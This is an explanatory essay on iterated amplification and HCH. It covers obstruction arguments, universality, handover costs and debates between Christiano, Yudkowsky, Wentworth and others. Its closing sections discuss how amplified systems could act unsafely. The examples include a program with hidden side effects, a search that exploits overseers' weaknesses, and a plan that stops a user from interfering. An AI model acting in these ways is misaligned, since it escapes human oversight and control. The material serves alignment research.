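Let 𝓛 be the set of all policies that someone could carry out with a perfect record of f for strings of up to N digits. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 adds a person who can listen for only N seconds and so contributes nothing beyond what is in the record. The amplified policy is therefore also in 𝓛, and repeated amplification can't produce a policy that gives f for strings of N + 1 digits.

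With ten-minute workers, N is 600. For a string of 601 digits, a billion workers can do no better than guess, while one person with one more second can answer. Passing the task from one worker to the next does not help, because the first cannot write down their brain state after 600 digits for the second to continue from. Ability also matters, because a person whose brain does not encode f will never answer, however long they listen.

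Whether such an obstruction matters depends on what f encodes. If f encodes random bits, any other random bits would do as well. If it encodes what the person values, Christiano thought the loss was tolerable, because a system with only a basic understanding of people could still avoid obvious disasters, leave people in control and learn the rest later. One reader objected that a fast system with a poor idea of what people consider terrible could do great harm while people were still formally in control. Christiano's worst case was an f that encodes how to behave effectively, for instance how to make accurate predictions, because a policy without f might then lose out to one that has it.

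Real knowledge is seldom like f, which has no structure that anyone could explain. People can usually put part of what they know into words, so a real obstruction would probably lack a sharp boundary. Christiano was most interested in an obstruction of this kind, in which concepts are slightly too complicated for any single copy to understand.

### Doubts about the ordering

Readers of Christiano's definitions objected that ⪰ leaves many pairs of policies unranked. If one policy is better at law and another at medicine, neither is at least as good as the other in every situation. Likewise, a new policy that improves almost every answer doesn't count as better if it is slightly worse on one. One reader suggested comparing averages over the situations we expect to arise. This is much weaker, as the reader acknowledged, because a policy can do well on average and still fail disastrously in a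 rare situation.

A better policy may also be a worse starting point for amplification. For example, a worker who answers most questions well but never asks for help may do better alone than one who knows less but is good at splitting questions, yet do worse when each has a thousand copies of itself to call on. Christiano's definition of reachability allows for this, because the next policy in a chain can be any policy no better than the last amplification. One reader thought this made the definition of little use, because it gives no method for choosing which worse policy to amplify. Another pointed out that there are exponentially many candidates. A third defended the loose definition, arguing that if we only amplified A repeatedly, B might be reachable from A and C from B while C remained unreachable from A, and obstructions would then not match up with reachability.

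The circularity objection is more fundamental. Dividing policies into low and high requires a standard of good behaviour, which Christiano had wanted amplification to supply.

For the narrower question about labour and time, we can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a task with a clear score, such as the share of puzzles a group solves, so that any two groups can be ranked. But a trainer who keeps the highest-scoring model after every round may still get stuck at a point that a different choice would have avoided. A plateau in an experiment is therefore evidence that one particular procedure is blocked, but it does not prove that every chain is.

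### Universality thresholds

Obstructions depend on the worker. There may be a universality threshold somewhere between Christiano's four-year-old and his adult with a few days. A worker at this threshold has just enough ability and working time, and can handle just large enough messages, for large enough groups of its copies to become arbitrarily smart.

Christiano discussed the size of messages in *Universality and security amplification*. He wanted each worker to see only questions too simple to contain an argument that could turn the worker against the group, so he needed a measure of how complex a question is. He imagined drawing questions at random. Half of the time, the process first draws a bigger question and then picks one of its sub-questions. If µ(Q) is the probability of drawing Q, the complexity of Q is

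k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so that rare questions count as complex. "When did [a] happen?", where [a] points to some event, is fairly simple, because it comes up in asking whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu, and so on. If every big question has 16 sub-questions, each sub-question inherits 1/32 of its probability. The sub-question is then simpler than the big one as long as the big one accounts for no more than 1/32 of the total probability of all the questions that could have led to it. This means leaving out about five bits of information about the original. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected that someone could improve on it.

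Workers keep splitting questions until they reach a foundational complexity, k⁰, at which questions are too simple to split again. A low k⁰ makes manipulation harder but leaves less for any worker to understand. Christiano called a worker limited in this way an "impoverished overseer". It can respond only to the billion most common questions, which is the number of three-word messages possible with a thousand-word vocabulary. It also loses skills that a person can use only on the whole task, such as a translator's.

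In principle, someone could write all the answers down in a table. If the impoverished overseer is universal, looking things up in this table often enough would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Christiano called such a set of questions a core for reasoning. If people are universal, some core must exist, since every question that a person can put into words in a lifetime would together form one. This doesn't show that ten-minute workers could use such a core, because many of those questions would take far longer than ten minutes to read. The hard part is showing that a small core is enough. Assuming that amplification works well, Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that it would use a core that researchers understand, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use a messy one learned from people.

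A universal group need not know everything that one person knows. For example, it may not know French and have to consult a dictionary. Christiano accepted such gaps as long as the group learns a good way to use the information around it, including other people's expertise. Universality therefore depends on what the group can work out from the data it receives.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano defined "ascription universality" to capture the idea that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. This is a stronger demand than Turing universality, which a relay of clerks already has. Clerks can run a chess program without knowing why it chooses one move over another. To be ascription universal, they would also have to be able to answer questions about whatever the program could be said to know. Christiano thought that the alignment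 of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property. HCH would lack it if some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding.

A worker's ability could also set a limit that more time would not remove. Yudkowsky gave the example of a Go-playing network that chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs it from there, and repeats the process. If the original network would eventually stop improving however long it ran, the amplified network will too, because its only standard for judging moves comes from the original. AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model for amplification, avoids this limit because the rules of Go determine who has won.

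Christiano agreed that amplification, and therefore HCH, cannot do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. He did not think this was a strong objection, because he expected people, even those with only a short time, to eventually converge on good enough answers.

### What each handover costs

A simple model shows how quickly handovers use up a worker's time. Its figures are invented for illustration. For each worker in a relay,

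useful time = working time − orientation cost − time to write notes.

Suppose one person could finish a task in 60 minutes. If ten-minute workers in a relay each spend four minutes reading and two minutes writing, they have four minutes left for the task, so the relay needs 15 workers. Together they work for 150 minutes, 2.5 times as long as the person alone. If reading takes eight minutes, they have no time left for the task, and no number of workers can finish it.

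| Working time (minutes) | Reading | Writing | Useful time | Workers needed | Total labour (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 150 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 600 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | No number is enough | – |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 120 |

Doubling the working time rescues a task that an unlimited supply of ten-minute workers could not do.

The table holds reading time constant, but notes tend to grow. Suppose the task takes two minutes to understand, and every ten minutes of progress adds one minute of reading for the next worker. The first ten-minute worker contributes six useful minutes, the second 5.4 and the third 4.86. Each worker closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 60 minutes of useful work, so the relay's total never reaches 60. It is 54 minutes after 22 workers and 59.4 after 44.

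Progress in this relay is measured by a score that has a threshold, as in Christiano's definition of an obstruction. With twenty-minute workers, the threshold rises to 160 minutes, and five people finish the task. Greater ability has a similar effect. If the ten-minute workers read twice as fast, their threshold would be 140 minutes.

A tree can keep each worker's reading from growing. If a worker takes two minutes to read a question, one minute to write each sub-question, one minute to read each reply, and two minutes to combine the replies, ten minutes is enough for three sub-questions. After ten levels of splitting, the tree has 59,049 workers at the bottom, yet nobody has read more than one question and three replies. This relies on factored cognition, because each sub-question has to make sense within two minutes. If understanding one takes eight minutes of background reading, the tree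 stalls as the relay did.

We can only guess how much time short-lived workers would need to get oriented in serious research. In a forum discussion that compared the workers in HCH to generations of alchemists, one participant thought that scientists who each lived for a week might need only a day or two to learn what the others had found, which would leave most of the week for new work. Another could easily imagine a scientist spending the whole week catching up, only to be replaced by someone who does the same.

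The second participant thought the answer depends on how much a worker has to carry forward. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, a single table of numbers holds everything needed for the next step, so workers could take turns without losing anything. A scientist, by contrast, may need to remember which approaches have failed, what each failure suggested and why one direction looked better than another, and this may not fit into a short summary. Christiano replied that the idea was to spread such knowledge over many workers, so that no single worker would need to hold all of it. He called it an open question whether this works, and asked for examples of knowledge that cannot be spread this way.

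### Why a wasteful tree can still be cheap to train

A relay that takes 2.5 times as much labour as one person seems inefficient, and a tree that repeats its own work seems even more so. Christiano answered that training uses only a few workers at any moment, because the distilled model replaces the rest. Waste in the tree may therefore require more rounds of training, but it does not multiply the labour by the size of the tree.

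Clumsy splitting enlarges the tree far more than it adds to the work of training. In the tree with thirty levels and two helpers per worker, if clumsy splitting means that each worker needs five helpers, the bottom level becomes about 870 billion times as large. Training still takes thirty rounds, but each sample question needs six turns of work instead of three. If clumsy splitting instead makes each split half as effective, the tree needs sixty levels and becomes about a billion times as large, while training takes sixty rounds instead of thirty. In both cases the work of training only doubles, provided that everything else about it stays the same.

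The same reasoning applies when one branch needs something that another branch has found. The second participant feared that short-lived workers would miss such connections. Christiano replied that a worker can have the entire other branch rerun as part of answering its own question. This would take an absurd amount of computation in a full tree, but in training it is one more call to the model. For the same reason, a lemma that workers prove thousands of times across the tree adds little computation in training.

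Using more workers may also replace some flashes of insight. Christiano suggested imitating them with a brute-force search through ideas that a person might propose. If one ten-minute worker in a million would find the right idea, three million workers have a 95 per cent chance of producing it, and about 22 levels of two-way splitting are enough to create that many workers. The other workers must be able to recognise the right idea without being fooled by proposals that only look good. A larger search does not help if no worker has any chance of finding the idea.

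Christiano's reply about the resources required depends on what the model can learn. By the last round of such a search, each helper has to produce in one turn the best idea that about two million workers would have found. Training has to turn the search into an ability that no ten-minute worker had, and it may or may not succeed. Christiano expected the pace of training to depend mostly on how well the underlying machine learning can learn new things.

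The gain in each round must also exceed what distillation loses. Suppose one copy solves 50 per cent of a set of problems, a group of three solves 60 per cent, and distillation loses two points. The next model solves 58 per cent, and the process can continue. If the group spends so much time reading and writing that it solves only 51 per cent, the next model solves 49 per cent, and further rounds make matters worse. Errors that build up have the same effect. When reading takes up the entire shift, the group gains nothing, so there is no improvement to distil.

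The finished model must also avoid the tree's wasted computation. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown relative to other AI projects would almost certainly doom an alignment scheme. A model that has to write out most of the tree before it answers would bring the waste back.

The saving reduces the number of workers but doesn't shorten their shifts, because a real person still has to work a full shift at the top of each sample question. If each round needs 10,000 new ten-minute samples, thirty rounds take 50,000 hours, or 25 working years. If a worker needs an eight-hour day to do more than the reading, the same thirty rounds take 2.4 million hours, or 1,200 working years.

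## Thought experiments about knowledge that takes longer than one worker's life to learn

Iterated amplification can use labour inefficiently, but each worker can work only briefly, and some knowledge takes a person months to acquire. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) asked how a group could come to use such knowledge when none of its members works long enough to learn it. In the discussion that followed, Christiano and several readers tried to work out what a short-lived worker cannot pass on.

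### Algebra by the end of the day

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that amplification could not get past. Yudkowsky imagined copies of a smart worker who knows arithmetic but little other mathematics. Each copy runs for one day, long enough to understand algebra, and then stops for good. He asked how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the second derivatives of the network's error without writing them all out.

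A network with a million adjustable weights has a million first derivatives, which describe how steeply the error changes with each weight. The second derivatives describe how those slopes themselves change. They form a table called the Hessian, with a million rows and a million columns, and computing its trillion numbers at every step of training would take far too long. But training needs only the table's combined effect in a few directions. One way to estimate that effect is to compare all the slopes before and after moving the weights a little in the chosen direction.

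Yudkowsky picked Hessian-free optimisation because he knew of no everyday comparison that explains it. Someone who has never studied calculus can partly understand second derivatives by thinking about acceleration, but that won't let them use the method in an engineering design. Even if a good metaphor existed, he thought, a person without calculus would be very unlikely to think of it. He acknowledged that engineers no longer used the method, but this doesn't affect the argument.

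He also ruled out the easy solution of having the workers run a program supplied to them. A relay of clerks can run any program, including one much more intelligent than they are, but he compared a clerk doing this to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The workers in his challenge have to discover the method themselves, starting from arithmetic.

### IQ-90 workers and long-lived Christianos

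Yudkowsky then made the challenge harder, because he had understood Christiano to say that the workers in a realistic version might be less able than an average person. It was not obvious to him that any number of people with an IQ of 90 (lower than about three quarters of the population), each living for one day, could add up to a much smarter agent. He was not sure they would ever invent fire or the wheel.

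He was more hopeful about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he thought would partly remove the difficulty and "could do nice things", although other things might still go wrong. But he pointed out that the training scheme needs short shifts.

| Ability of the workers | Working time | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|---|
| Smart, new to mathematics | One day | Saw no way for them to invent Hessian-free optimisation |
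| IQ 90 | One day | Unsure that they would invent fire or the wheel |
| Equal to Christiano | Long | Could do nice things |
| IQ 90 | Long | Did not discuss |

Total labour isn't the problem in any of these cases, because Yudkowsky allowed any number of workers. In the original challenge, the supposed obstacle is working time, since the workers are smart and one who kept studying for a few months would presumably learn calculus. The IQ-90 version keeps the one-day limit but also lowers ability, so if those workers failed, we couldn't tell whether the cause was too little time or too little ability.

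The case he left out would help to separate them. People who lived for decades did master fire and invent the wheel, so if one-day workers of the same ability could not, their short lives would be the reason. However, the wheel seems a poor example of what short-lived workers would struggle with. A worker who arrives in the morning and finds a log rolling under a heavy stone can see what it does without reading a note or knowing how anyone thought of it. Hessian-free optimisation is a better test, because someone who has only just learned algebra can't understand a page of its formulas.

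The dispute is over Christiano's expectation that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He gave no argument for it in his reply, but proposed an experiment instead. He would not use Hessian-free optimisation as the task, because designing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought amplification could do things that seemed harder to him, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would count as harder. He hoped they could find simple tasks on which their predictions differed, and then test them.

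### Alchemists and scientists who live for a week

In the comments, one reader proposed a different task, working out how to upload a human brain and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. The reader thought this would take the equivalent of at least a year's reasoning by a competent scientist, who would have to keep gathering knowledge and drawing conclusions from it. Christiano replied that amplification splits up the problem rather than the scientist's year of reasoning, so no branch of the tree has to match what the scientist would have been thinking at a given point in that year.

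He then asked whether the reader really believed that 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, could not match one scientist thinking for a year. The reader would have been surprised if they couldn't, but became more doubtful as the shifts got shorter. The table gives the reader's estimates, with total labour counted at 24 hours a day.

| Workers | Working time | Total labour | One scientist to match | The reader's view |
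|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 week | 1,900 years | For a year | Plausible |
| 1 trillion | 10 minutes | 19 million years | For a year | More sceptical |
| 10 million | 10 minutes | 190 years | For a week | No, unless they act as "human transistors" |

"Human transistors" are workers who carry out steps of a computation that none of them understands. In the last row, the group has almost 10,000 times as much labour as the single scientist, and the reader still expected it to fail. The reader is clearly claiming that the limit is each worker's time, and that it starts to matter somewhere between ten minutes and a week.

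To explain it, the reader recalled an old post on the blog Slate Star Codex about alchemists whose lifespans limit how far their thinking can go. Each generation partly gets around this by condensing what it knows for the next, but the constraint is severe even with about thirty years to think, and would be far worse with thirty minutes. This reader guessed that scientists who live for a week could catch up in a day or two on decades or even centuries of reasoning by the rest of the group.

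Two days of catching up would fill 96 half-hour shifts, so the group would have to make the same notes about a hundred times shorter to leave a half-hour worker any time for new work. The lifespan a worker needs depends on how tightly people can condense the subject, so a week has no special importance. The reader's estimate of two days also seems optimistic. Students have excellent textbooks and still need years to absorb a few centuries of mathematics, so in a mature subject a scientist with a week to live might spend all of it catching up.

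If every worker must hold the whole subject in mind, there is a hard limit that adding workers doesn't raise. Christiano denied that every worker must do this. He suggested that the group could work out how to upload a brain by considering several approaches separately. Workers would judge each approach by checking it against many constraints and building models of the relevant phenomena. They would build a model by comparing hypotheses, and judge each hypothesis by how well it fits each of many observations. The reader agreed with all of this but still doubted that workers could divide up the resulting understanding.

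### Keeping half a theory each

Christiano answered that the group has to divide its knowledge as well as its work. One person might handle constraint A and another constraint B, while a third reasons about the theory that reality is whatever satisfies both.

An invented puzzle shows how this could work. The "theory" is a whole number from 0 to 14. Anna knows only that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and Ben knows only that it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Neither can tell whether the number is even. But Anna can list the candidates 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and Ben can cross out all but 8. A third worker who receives the 8 can report that the number is even without knowing either rule.

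If Anna's rule left a billion candidates, she couldn't write them all down in ten minutes. The group would need a cleverer question for her, or enough workers to check a billion numbers one by one. Either way, it could still get the answer. It would fail only if one worker had to hold both constraints in mind at once to see what follows from them, and each constraint took up the worker's whole shift.

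The reader who feared that a scientist would spend the whole week catching up thought creative science and engineering are often like this. This reader called what a researcher carries forward a "wide" state, and suspected that nobody can compress it into a short record for the problems we care most about.

The example was a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves. Short-lived workers can divide up the search if nothing learned in one branch helps with searching another, because each worker only has to pass a position down and a result back up. The search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could be divided this way. It uses a neural network to pick out promising moves, and the network learns only between games, so every worker could start with the same copy. But one could imagine an improved AlphaGo that updates the network while searching from a single position.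 What it learned in one branch would then change how it searched the next, and workers who each saw only one branch could not learn across branches in this way.

Christiano replied that the intuition network in AlphaGo corresponds to the distilled model, not to part of the amplification step. On that view, the group can still learn from experience, but it learns mostly between rounds of training. What one round finds gives the workers in the next round better helpers. This may be much slower than one person adjusting her approach over an afternoon, and Christiano didn't claim otherwise. He asked whether modern science had produced any understanding that many short-lived people could not share.

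We can estimate how much work it might take to spread such understanding over many workers. Suppose a researcher has made 1,000 failed attempts at a problem and now has a new idea. A tree needs only 1,000 workers to check whether the idea resembles an earlier failure, with each worker comparing it to one attempt. But the lesson may lie in a combination of failures. There are 499,500 pairs of attempts, about 166 million groups of three and about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. The researcher who made the attempts might notice the pattern on a walk, without checking every combination.

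A well-designed tree wouldn't go through all of them either. Workers could first sort the attempts by what went wrong, then look for patterns within each kind. If the sorting is poor, the search takes an enormous amount of work, but some worker will eventually receive the right ten failures together. The limit is absolute only if that worker still couldn't see the pattern within one shift. The argument from wide state doesn't show that this happens, though it gives good reason to expect trees to be very inefficient at research.

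### Formal knowledge and how people find it

In an earlier discussion, Yudkowsky had given calculus as an example of knowledge that short-lived workers could not share. Christiano thought it was a bad example. He argued that anything people have formalised is easy to divide up, because workers can pass the formal statements around. Intuition helps a mathematician quickly reach results that would take a long time by formal steps, and amplification is good at replacing a long series of small steps.

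Workers who know only arithmetic can estimate the slope of y = x³ at x = 2. One can compute (2.01³ − 2³) / 0.01 and get 12.06. Another can use a step ten times smaller and get 12.006. A third can notice that the results are approaching 12. None of them has to understand derivatives, and the same is true for the two measurements of slope in Hessian-free optimisation.

But all three are following a method that somebody else had already worked out. Yudkowsky asked how the group would *invent* the method. To do that, some worker has to think of dividing those two small differences, and another has to see why the result is useful. They would not have calculus in formal notation to work from. Christiano's argument shows that short-lived workers can use a mathematical theory of any size once they have it in writing, but it leaves open whether they could have invented it.

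### Replacing an insight with a search

Insight is hard for amplification to reproduce because people don't know how they arrive at it. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One reader responded by asking about solutions that come to someone suddenly after hours or years of work on a problem. The reader suspected that the person spends this time building and testing different ways of thinking about the problem, then uses them to guide a search. But we can't observe ourselves doing this, so it is unclear how anyone would divide the work into sub-questions.

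Christiano's substitute was the brute-force search through ideas that people might propose. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the reader who had raised wide state objected that the group would need to order the possible solutions so that workers looked at different ones and covered them all. Ordering them can be difficult, for instance when a solution contains quantities that vary continuously. Christiano answered that workers could pick solutions at random.

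The size of the search depends heavily on whether workers can recognise partial progress. Suppose an insight consists of five steps, and a worker who already has the earlier steps has one chance in a thousand of finding the next. If workers can recognise each correct step, the group needs about 1,000 attempts per step, or 5,000 in all. If they can recognise only the finished insight, they have to try whole sequences of five steps, and the expected number of attempts rises to 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵. A person who thinks about a problem for months probably does something closer to the first kind of search, because their growing understanding helps them judge which half-finished ideas deserve more time.

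Exhaustive search could in principle find any idea that can be written down, even if each worker has only a short time. An idea that fits into 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, is one of about 10¹⁴³ messages, and a binary tree with 476 levels has enough workers to try them all. As in other large searches, though, the last distilled model would have to pick out the right message directly, and there is no reason to think that training could achieve this if only exhaustive search would find it.

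But more attempts can't make up for judges who can't recognize a good idea. Christiano acknowledged that the search only turns the problem of finding a good solution into the problem of evaluating solutions securely.

Some ideas are easy to judge. If a worker proposes a new way of training neural networks, others can run it and see whether the error falls faster than before, even if they know no calculus. Hessian-free optimisation may therefore be easier for short-lived workers to find than Yudkowsky supposed, although he would not have been satisfied with a method that works for reasons nobody in the group understands. An idea whose value appears only later is much harder to judge. A good research programme may produce nothing useful for years, and a ten-minute worker who reads a description of it may lack the experience to tell it from a bad one.

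### The translator's skill

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who took part in many of these discussions, raised the problem of skills that people have but cannot explain. A good translator, for example, learned from whole sentences and passages, and her skill depends on seeing text of that kind. If each worker sees only a fragment, the workers cannot use that skill, even if every one of them is a copy of the translator.

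A worker who has to translate the English word "bank" into French, and sees only that word, can't tell whether to write *banque* or *rive*. The worker can ask whether the passage is about money or a river, and another copy of the worker can answer. But a translator may also feel that a sentence in her draft sounds slightly too formal for the character who is speaking. She can't name the rule she is following, so she doesn't know which sub-question to ask, and a copy who sees only three words won't have the feeling at all.

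Christiano credited Wei Dai with the general argument, which is that a person's brain may store a good procedure for some task in a form the person can use only when given the same kind of input they learned from. Christiano had turned this into the obstruction in which a brain encodes a random function. He added that in science, a researcher may have to hold an entire hypothesis in mind before she can use her training.

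He conceded that amplification can recover such a skill only by learning it again from scratch. If the skill depends on facts about the world, the group also has to get those facts from the world. He accepted this, like other gaps in what a universal group knows, as long as people would still be universal if they had never trained for the task.

The group could, for example, start from millions of passages that professionals have translated. Some workers would propose rules for when a sentence sounds too formal, others would test each rule against the examples, and the group would keep the rules that predicted what the professionals had done. Rebuilding what one translator already has would take immense labour, and the method would fail wherever the examples contain too little information. But in principle, a group that can learn from examples does not need access to the translator's intuition.

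The reader who asked about creative insight wondered whether it was the same case as translation, and Christiano said it was. Both depend on mental processes that people can't inspect. But an insight is often easy to check once someone has it, whereas judging a translation takes the same skill with language as producing it. Searching through a million candidate translations is therefore of little help if the judges also see only three words at a time.

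A further objection was that someone else could build an AI system by the same method with larger pieces, so that each worker saw a whole page. That system would have the translator's skill from the start and might translate better than one built from tiny pieces. In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, a reader argued that a proposal that aims to keep up with other AI systems should at least keep up with minor variations of itself. Christiano had restricted his aim to matching systems that learn by trial and error. He said that copying human expertise raised different problems, and that he didn't think they all had clean answers.

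Wei Dai's example is mostly about message size rather than time. A translator can read a paragraph and translate it well within ten minutes, so giving each worker a whole paragraph would restore most of her skill without lengthening the shift. The scientist who needs months to absorb a hypothesis is different, because no ten-minute worker can reach the state in which her training is useful. If she can't put what she then knows into words, and no data exists from which others could learn it, short working time is a hard limit. In the prize announcement, Christiano listed this as something that might make his approach fail, describing important parts of thinking that are too big to learn safely from a person and that nobody can safely split up.

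The announcement also said that a single hard case would not settle the matter, because a convincing objection had to show that the natural ways round the problem fail too. By that standard, both examples fall short: the random function example proves its point only for an artificial case, and the translator example is realistic but has a workaround, even if it is resource-intensive. Nobody in these exchanges gave an example of scientific knowledge that was both realistic and provably impossible to share.

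### Wentworth's critique of problem factorisation

Wentworth thought the defenders were asking for the wrong kind of evidence. In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), he described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect one to work. He argued that real bureaucracies do badly because coordination is difficult, even though most people in them are decent and want to help. This was his reply to the possible defence that HCH, unlike real bureaucracies, would avoid office politics because its workers all want to help. He warned that the essay expressed his intuitions and was less kind than his considered opinions.

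Wentworth gave more technical reasons in a later exchange about simulated copies of Yudkowsky. The proposal was that many copies, each running for three months, might together produce what a single copy would produce in six. He thought this plainly wouldn't work in general. Many computations can't be sped up much by running them in parallel without exponentially many resources. If the copies work one after another instead, each can pass on only a limited amount of what it has learned, and presumably many computations can't be done with such a limit imposed at regular intervals. Having each copy imitate a single logic gate would avoid both problems, but he argued that the copies' good intentions would then no longer make the whole system safe.

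The point about parallel work doesn't apply to workers who wait for one another's answers. The bottleneck is a better objection, and it is more serious when shifts are shorter. At 250 words a minute, a worker who spends a whole ten-minute shift reading can read 2,500 words. A copy with three working months has about 520 hours, and if it spends a tenth of them reading, it can read 780,000 words, as much as several long books. With that much reading time, the limit on how much a copy can read is less likely to be the problem than the parts of the first copy's understanding that it never manages to put into words.

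Workers can also leave a large archive and look up only what they need, so a narrow channel between two people need not limit the whole group. In theory, then, the bottleneck makes work slow and resource-intensive, but it is a hard limit only for knowledge that nobody can write down or that a reader must take in all at once. Wentworth's opponent in the exchange thought the arrangement was probably far from the best one. He had described it to illustrate how AI systems might stay safe as they handed work on to their successors, not to show that it would be efficient.

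Wentworth also said that everyday life gives us ample reason to doubt that problems split up in this way, and that when Ought tried roughly this experiment with people, it did not work at all. A supporter of amplification had already answered this kind of objection in an earlier discussion. The supporter had never expected a few people to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook they hadn't read, and didn't think Ought had either. Ought had talked about much larger trees, in which software would do some of the splitting or reuse strategies that had worked before. It also chose tasks where success would be a strong argument for the method, and failure at them is only weak evidence against it.

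This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a few dozen people fail, a supporter can always say that the task needed a billion. Everyday experience is weak evidence for the same reason, since no company has ever had a billion employees who each worked for ten minutes. Still, splitting hard problems has been inefficient at the scales people have tried, and an advocate of amplification has to explain why the inefficiency would not keep growing at larger scales.

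In 2018, a commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break even the design of Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces, without acting as human transistors. The commenter added that good demonstrations might appear within one or two years. In these demonstrations, a group could leave parts of the reasoning as stubs, with an ordinary person supplying the answer, and fill in the details of any part that a critic challenged.

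Two years later, another reader asked whether the demonstrations had arrived. The commenter replied that they had not. Researchers were making reasonable progress on physics problems, which the commenter considered easier than designing the algorithm, but the work had gone much more slowly than hoped.

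## Arguments over whether many short-lived workers stay safe as a group

Even if a group of one-day workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, it would be of little use for alignment if nobody could trust its designs. Short shifts were attractive partly because they seemed safer, as well as for the training data they supplied. A model that imitates ten minutes of someone's work only has to reproduce behaviour that people have seen many times, and a reviewer can read everything the person wrote in that time. Nobody has observed a person who thinks for 10,000 years, and that person's goals might change.

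### What long thought could do to a person's values

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, objected to plans that leave important decisions to a simulated person who thinks for thousands of years. He thought that asking a copy of himself to think about morality for ten thousand years and then decide what to do risked value drift, a gradual change in what someone cares about. Asking ten copies to spend a week each on ten theorems and return proofs or counterexamples seemed much safer to him. The two requests differ in subject as well as duration, and working on a theorem gives a copy little reason to reconsider its values.

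One reader asked why the long-lived copy couldn't spend its first few years working out how to prevent drift. Armstrong expected to fail at this with only the resources inside the simulation, though he thought company might help. The reader was more worried that a person alone for even a few years would go mad. Another participant suggested simulating a pleasant town for the researchers, with at least 30 people and ideally a few hundred, including friends and family. Armstrong remarked that everyone would see the flaws in a plan to lock safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years, yet people accept much the same plan when it involves a simulation.

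The group's conclusions in HCH can drift even though no worker lives long enough to go mad or change its values much. For example, workers who pass along a description of someone's values could change it beyond recognition, even if each changes only a word or two. Christiano acknowledged that neither HCH nor one long-lived thinker is automatically aligned.

### What imitation was supposed to guarantee

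Yudkowsky thought the most interesting part of Christiano's proposal was that it imitates people. When trainers reward a model for a result they can check, the model may also produce other effects. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would write only what the programmer would have written.

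However, exact imitation is very hard. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is easier to build a Go program that beats a particular master than one whose play a scholar can't tell from the master's. He also thought that a small inexactness could matter a great deal. A model that behaved just like Christiano with slightly lower intelligence would probably be safe, but one that merely seemed human to a human judge could have any property the judge couldn't detect.

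Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible, and he didn't rely on it. He planned for a smarter overseer to inspect each model, with some access to its internal workings, and for separate methods to find situations where the model would behave badly. He said that if someone convinced him that either part of this plan was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. Because the smarter overseer would itself be an amplified group, every round after the first depends on whether the group is safe, even though short samples of human work may make the first round easy to check.

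### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The replies make sense in Chinese, although the person doesn't understand them. Yudkowsky added that if the room orders food from a restaurant, the person can't make it order something they like.

Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano to say what the tree of workers would look like before any distillation. As Yudkowsky recalled it, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around other workers' phone numbers, while nobody has any concept of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

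Yudkowsky objected that a worker's good intentions can only affect what the worker understands. If the group uses Hessian-free optimisation to train a powerful network, a worker who multiplies two numbers during the training can't tell whether the network will design medicines or break into power stations. Yudkowsky also imagined letting good people who operate a Turing machine depart from its rules whenever they saw fit. He thought this wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to do it.

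The objection is strongest for clerks who run a program they don't understand. In Cotra's house-buying example, most workers can see what their question is for, and a clone asked to list the houses whose owners are on holiday could refuse. But splitting a task can hide its purpose. One worker might identify the most common lock in a neighbourhood, another might explain how that lock works, and a third might say when the streets are empty. Each answer is harmless on its own, and only a worker who sees all three would suspect a burglary.

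### Raising capability without harmful optimisation

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search for whatever scores well on some measure and may find something harmful. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds only capability, and repeat. By induction, if the first model is free of harmful optimisation and neither amplification nor distillation introduces any, every later model is free of it too.

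Christiano gave an example of how a sensible way of splitting a question can make a group of workers unsafe. A worker deciding what to do for a user might ask one helper "What does the user want?" and another "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both helpers may be honest, but the first answer is only a guess, and the second helper looks for whatever scores highest according to that guess. If the user would interfere with the highest-scoring plan, a plan that also stopped the user from interfering would score even higher. Christiano preferred to ask what to do *given that* this is the best current guess about the user's values, because the answer can then be to go back and ask the user. He also wanted workers to notice and reject any reasoning that led towards making sure "this meddlesome human" couldn't stop them.

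A search for good ideas carries a similar risk. Yudkowsky considered a group that generates proposals and keeps those its workers approve of. He expected that a search much smarter than the workers would find proposals that exploited their weaknesses, since people "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that aligned workers can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if it can add capability without unaligned optimisation. This is a difficulty for his suggestion of replacing insight with brute-force search, because a search through three million proposals could also turn up bad ideas that look convincing.

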